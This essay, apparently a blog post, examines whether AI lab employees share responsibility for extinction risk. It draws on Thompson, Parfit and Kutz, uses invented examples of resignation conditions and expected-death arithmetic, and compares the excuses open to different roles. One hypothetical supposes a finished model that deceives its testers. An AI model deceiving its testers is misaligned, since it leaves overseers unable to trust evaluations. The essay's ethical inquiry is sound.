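In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, the blogger Lovkush describes one conversation at a house party, which Lovkush admits to remembering badly, with a lab researcher who worked on capabilities. Lovkush suggested that lab employees should publish their personal red lines. The researcher thought people would copy out some standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed a shorter declaration every six months, saying only that the person had reflected on the risks and benefits and had decided to stay or leave, and after that a regular private discussion. The researcher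 disliked this too, and thought it would be like an inquisition. When Lovkush asked whether AI could cause human extinction within the next few decades, the researcher answered, "Yes, of course."

Lovkush was confident that part of the researcher believed they should not work at Anthropic. The researcher's expression is weak evidence for this, because they had just heard a stranger call their job evil. The objection to red lines was also reasonable. A vague red line can be worse than none because it lets a person feel principled without committing them to anything.

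A condition is useful if it follows from the person's actual reason for staying, and if somebody else could tell whether it had been met. These examples are invented:

| Reason for staying | Vague condition | Condition that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| "We are more careful than our rivals." | "I'll leave if we become reckless." | "I'll leave if we release a model after our own evaluators have said in writing that they can't trust the tests." |
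| "If we stopped, the others would race ahead." | "I'll stop when the race is over." | "I'll leave if our main rivals accept a pause with outside inspections and we refuse." |
| "I can change things from inside." | "I'll leave if I lose my influence." | "I'll leave if I make three written objections in a year and none of them changes a decision." |

Conditions like these would test whether an employee's stated reason for staying affected her decision. There has already been at least one occasion for such a test. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more powerful models safely. An employee who had written that she was staying because of that commitment would have had to decide that month whether she had meant it. She might have concluded that the change was justified, but she would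 have had to defend that conclusion against what she had written earlier, and a friend could have read both.

Written conditions would also work as a remedy. The danger from AI grows gradually, so an employee may never notice that she has a decision to make, which was Richard Feynman's trouble at Los Alamos. A written condition sets a date for her to think about it. It would help with the normalisation of deviance too, since she would compare the latest model with what she thought acceptable three years ago rather than with last month's model.

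Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind is an example of an employee acting on a definite line, although his concern was military use, not extinction. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his months of campaigning inside the company against a deal with no restrictions on how the military could use its AI. DeepMind had promised never to let its AI be used in weapons, and anyone could compare that promise with the deal. Turner resigned when the campaign failed.

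Coxon's resignation shows the limits of the method. If he had written "I'll leave if Anthropic cuts corners on safety", he would still work there, because by his own account the company hadn't done so. He left because of where he thought the race was heading, and it is hard to write a checkable condition for that. So an employee needs to reconsider the whole question from time to time, even if no condition on her list has been met. She should also be free to change the list, provided she does so in writing and before a condition is met.

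Employees could also make their conditions collective. An engineer who thinks that resigning alone would achieve nothing could promise to stop work on a certain kind of model if 300 of her colleagues made the same promise. Nobody would have to act until the 300th person signed. This would greatly weaken the argument that "no one can stop alone" inside a single company, and the number of signatures would be informative even if it never reached 300.

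## Whether shared work reduces each person's responsibility

Suppose an engineer has promised to stop work once 300 colleagues promise the same. While she waits for them to sign, she may feel that the danger isn't really her responsibility. Psychologists can explain why she feels this way, but not whether she is right, which depends on whether sharing the work makes her less responsible.

### The problem of many hands

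In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means.

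In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extends his earlier argument to companies behind disasters such as oil spills. He points out that blaming every member of an organisation equally ignores how much their responsibility varies, and that individuals still bear the consequences of any penalty when only the organisation is blamed. He thinks it is much more useful to ask two ordinary questions about each person: whether her acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted freely, knowing what she was doing.

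Whether a researcher helped cause a harm, whether she is to blame for it and whether she now has a duty to act are separate questions. Suppose a junior engineer fixes a bug in a lab's training software in March, and in June the finished model turns out to deceive its testers. Her fix helped cause this, but she isn't to blame if she had no way of knowing. Once she knows in June, she may have a duty to act even though she has done nothing wrong. *Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, lists the usual conditions for blame: freedom, foreseeability, wrongdoing, causation and the capacity to act. A duty to act doesn't require all of these. For example, someone who sees a child drowning should pull him out even if someone else pushed him in.

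Geoffrey Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, is an attempt to deny that he helped cause the result. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it also works for whoever would have replaced her, and for that person's replacement, until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same thing.

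Blame also isn't a fixed amount to be divided among everyone involved. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, nobody thinks each is guilty of half a murder. If it took both bullets to kill, each assassin did contribute less to the death, but that is because his bullet wasn't enough to kill, not because there were two assassins.

### Parfit's rescue missions

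In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued against the "share-of-the-total view", which holds that each person's contribution is the total divided by the number of contributors. It is the first mistake he discusses in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

In one of his cases, a flood threatens a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You are one of five people available, but you could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If all five of you go to the mine, your share of the lives saved is 100/5, or 20, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so by joining them you save no additional lives and let the ten people die.

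In another case, you are one of only four possible rescuers, and all hundred people die if any of the four doesn't join. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so on the share view you should save the fifty, but then fifty more people die than if you had joined.

Parfit instead compares everything that would happen if you did one thing with everything that would happen if you did the other. By that test, joining saves nobody extra in the first case and a hundred people in the second. The fifth rescuer in the first case is like the person who would take a researcher's job if she left. If an equally good replacement would start right away, her staying does little harm and little good. If she uses this argument to excuse her part in the danger, she can't consistently take credit for the diseases AI cures.

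### The harmless torturers

Parfit also thought that people wrongly ignore tiny effects. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim, who each turn a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. It would be absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped doing wrong.

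Shrader-Frechette (1987), who was interested in the slight harms that Chernobyl and Bhopal may have done to many people, accepted this conclusion but found Parfit's three main arguments for it "highly questionable". One difficulty is whether a pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to notice.

The difficulty with imperceptible effects is little help to an AI researcher, because her work changes the probability of an outcome, not how someone feels. Parfit noted that we can plausibly say an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance. He imagined a nuclear engineer considering a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Most of us think the engineer should take that chance seriously, and would think so even more if the reactor had thousands of parts with similar chances of failing.

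Some harms don't depend on any one person. When two men shoot someone at once and either shot alone would have killed, neither man's shot makes the victim's death any more certain. In 1984 Parfit said that each man acts wrongly because they harm the victim together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Eggleston's argument that this claim commits Parfit to the view that merely taking part can matter morally, which would undermine Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share view.

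Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we can always rely on the effects of single acts. He separated whether an act makes things worse from whether the person who did it deserves blame, which depends on what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. If they planned the shooting together, each did wrong when he agreed, because his agreement made the other man more likely to shoot.

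Parfit's reasoning in the draft also applies to the claim that no lab can stop alone. Suppose the world is safe only if two labs both stop, and one lab stopping alone changes nothing. His reasoning implies that each should stop if there is any chance the other will, since stopping can't make matters worse and might make them better. So an executive who uses this claim to defend racing needs to argue that stopping alone would be harmful or require too great a sacrifice, not just that it would be useless.

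### Eight hundred million deaths and 5,000 people

Some invented numbers show how different the two ways of counting are. They are not an estimate of anyone's real effect.

| Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| A 10% risk to 8 billion people | 800 million |
| That total divided among 5,000 contributors | 160,000 each |
| One person raises the risk by one in a million | 8,000 more |
| One person lowers the risk by one in a million | 8,000 fewer |

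On the share view, a lab of 5,000 people could halve each person's responsibility by hiring 5,000 more. Each share would fall to 80,000, but the world would be no safer. Under Parfit's method, the researcher's figure stays at 8,000 however many colleagues she has, unless the size of the team changes what her work achieves.

Under the share view, a pretraining researcher and a safety researcher are also each responsible for 160,000 deaths, even if one is raising the risk and the other is lowering it, because dividing a total number of deaths can't show that someone prevented any. If a researcher who raises the risk by one in a million moves to a job where she lowers it by the same amount, she reduces expected deaths by 16,000. Whether she raises or lowers the risk therefore matters far more than how many people share the work.

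The individual figures don't add up to the total. If all 5,000 people raised the risk by one in a million and their effects were additive, they would add 0.5 percentage points, or 40 million expected deaths. The rest of the 800 million would have to come from elsewhere, such as other companies. Individual effects can also add up to more than the total. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins because two of three judges vote for her. She wouldn't have won if either judge had voted against her or if she hadn't debated, so each of the three people made the whole difference to one victory. The 8,000 is therefore the difference in expected deaths between a world in which one person does the work and a world in which that person doesn't, rather than a share of the 800 million.

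In practice the direction is often the hardest thing to know. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that her work lowers the risk by one in a million, and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount because it lets the lab release its next model sooner. The expected number of deaths she prevents is:

(0.6 × 8,000) − (0.4 × 8,000) = 1,600

If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the sum becomes:

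(0.6 × 8,000) − (0.4 × 16,000) = −1,600

Her work would then add 1,600 expected deaths, even though it is more likely to help than to harm. She therefore has to consider how bad it would be if she were wrong, as well as how likely she is to be helping. A full calculation would also include the benefits of AI, such as any lives that new medicines would save.

### Kutz on taking part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that any method of counting individual effects can solve the problem. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), he argues that if people are responsible only for the effects they produce, and no individual makes a difference, then no one is accountable for what we do together.

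In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) uses the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz still treats every one of them as implicated in the firestorm, because each had what he calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something that a group is doing. Similarly, when one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", though neither made one alone.

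According to Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer sets out in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong or a harm is accountable for what the group does together, whatever difference she makes herself. This rules out the common defences that she changed nothing and that she had no control over the result.

Kutz also considers people who say they never joined the larger project. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who works in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project. The same reply would apply to an infrastructure engineer at a frontier lab who says her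 software would run a weather model just as well. That may be true, but she gets up at three in the morning to restart failed chips because her company is training a frontier model.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology here. Kutz argues that Miriam couldn't sincerely keep up her excuse, but some people rationalise well enough to keep one up for a whole career. Pauer-Studer would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of her organisation, rather than whether she feels any strain in believing it. This is an improvement, because under Kutz's test the people who are best at deceiving themselves would be the least complicit.

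It is less clear what lab employees would be complicit in. The Dresden airmen meant to bomb a city, but nobody at a frontier lab is trying to cause extinction. Lab employees work together to build a powerful model, and in doing so they expose other people to a risk. On Kutz's account, they are accountable for imposing that risk if it is wrong to impose it, but his principle can't show that it is wrong.

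Kutz and Parfit differ most over someone like Joe Carlsmith, who thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good. He is right on Parfit's method if his own work reduces the danger, but on Kutz's he would still share accountability for what Anthropic does. These conclusions could both be true. For example, a civil servant who stays in a cruel ministry to secretly give people exit visas is right to stay, even though she is part of the ministry.

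Parfit's method seems better for deciding whether to take or leave a job. If a safety researcher resigned to avoid complicity and the risk rose by one in a million as a result, her resignation would have caused 8,000 expected deaths. But on that method alone, a perfectly replaceable engineer at a reckless lab would seem to bear little responsibility, even though a thousand such engineers could build the model together. Kutz gives a better account of why outsiders may demand an explanation from anyone who knowingly takes part, including those who make the project safer.

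### Excuses for an engineer, a safety researcher and a chief executive

The best case for reduced responsibility is that many employees don't know important facts, can't stop a launch, can't tell whether their work does harm, and answer to leaders with far more control. These excuses have little to do with the number of people involved, and they apply much more to some employees than to others.

| Excuse | Junior engineer | Safety researcher | Chief executive |
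|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Lack of authority | Strong for the launch, weak for her own work | Fairly strong for the launch, weak for her own reports | Very weak |
| Unclear effects | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Partial |
| Leaders' greater control | Partial | Partial | None |

Ignorance excuses people only for what they could not reasonably have known. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) makes this argument about developers whose civilian AI ends up being used in wars. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head is still responsible if he refuses to think about where it will land. If a junior engineer honestly doesn't know that the lab's evaluator distrusts the latest safety tests, we shouldn't blame her for not objecting to them. But she can't claim to be unaware of the general danger when her colleagues describe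 it in the newspapers. Safety researchers usually know more than almost anyone, though they may not learn what managers did with their findings.

The chief executive may know less about the tests than she does, because the summary he read left out her doubts, but that is a poor excuse. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing that particular mistake, if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. A chief executive who rewards fast launches should expect bad news not to reach him, and should go looking for it.

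The engineer has no authority to cancel a launch, so she bears less blame for it than the people who do. She does have authority over her own labour, but how much depends on her alternatives, since resigning may be easy for someone with three other offers and very hard for someone whose visa depends on the job. The safety researcher can't block a release either, but she alone decides whether her report is honest.

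Thompson thinks that executives who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose the storm, but he is still responsible for what he does in it. Thompson's modern example is the regulators of offshore drilling, who may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water but could have insisted on more spending on safety. Similarly, a chief executive who can't end the race may still be able to delay a launch for a month while his staff repeat a test that nobody trusts.

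Someone who is unsure what effects her action will have can be blameless even if it turns out to do harm. In his 1988 draft, Parfit imagines ten miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, with an equal chance of each. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another gate does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, although one of the others would certainly have saved all ten. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher could choose a project that will almost certainly help a little over one that might help a lot but might also speed up a dangerous launch.

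However, this excuse only holds for people who have made some effort to find out. An engineer who has never asked whether faster training makes the world more or less safe has little excuse for not knowing. The chief executive may be just as unsure whether his decisions raise or lower the risk, but he can pay people to investigate, and his decisions can have much larger effects. If one of them raised the risk by one in a thousand, it would add 8 million expected deaths, a thousand times the engineer's figure.

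A lab head's greater control makes him more responsible, but it doesn't automatically make a researcher at his lab less responsible, because they aren't dividing a fixed amount of blame. His control reduces her responsibility only for what she couldn't affect because of it. She can reasonably attribute the launch date to him, but not her own decision to spend another year making his models more powerful.

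### What each person should do next

Thompson thinks the damage an organisation does can seem far greater than the sum of everyone's faults, even after we have blamed each person as much as she deserves. He proposes that organisations make particular people responsible for finding and fixing weaknesses in their structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if this is neglected. At a lab, one person's job might be to check that evaluators' doubts reach the people who approve launches. She would need to be independent, which is easier for an outsider, but also to know where problems tend to go unnoticed, which is easier for an insider with friends in every team. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, and that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

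Employees without such a job still have duties. *Taxing Meat*, an article about antibiotic resistance, argues that members of a group responsible for a harm owe a fair share of the effort to prevent it, even if nobody could detect the difference each of them makes. On that view, an engineer has a duty to help make her lab safer even if her own help would have almost no noticeable effect.

An engineer may also be able to do more with others than alone. In 1984 Parfit suggested that someone who has done the best she can alone should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better, and whether she could persuade it to. Even if the engineer's resignation would change nothing, she might be able to persuade her colleagues to refuse a particular project or, if she is waiting for 300 signatures, help collect them.
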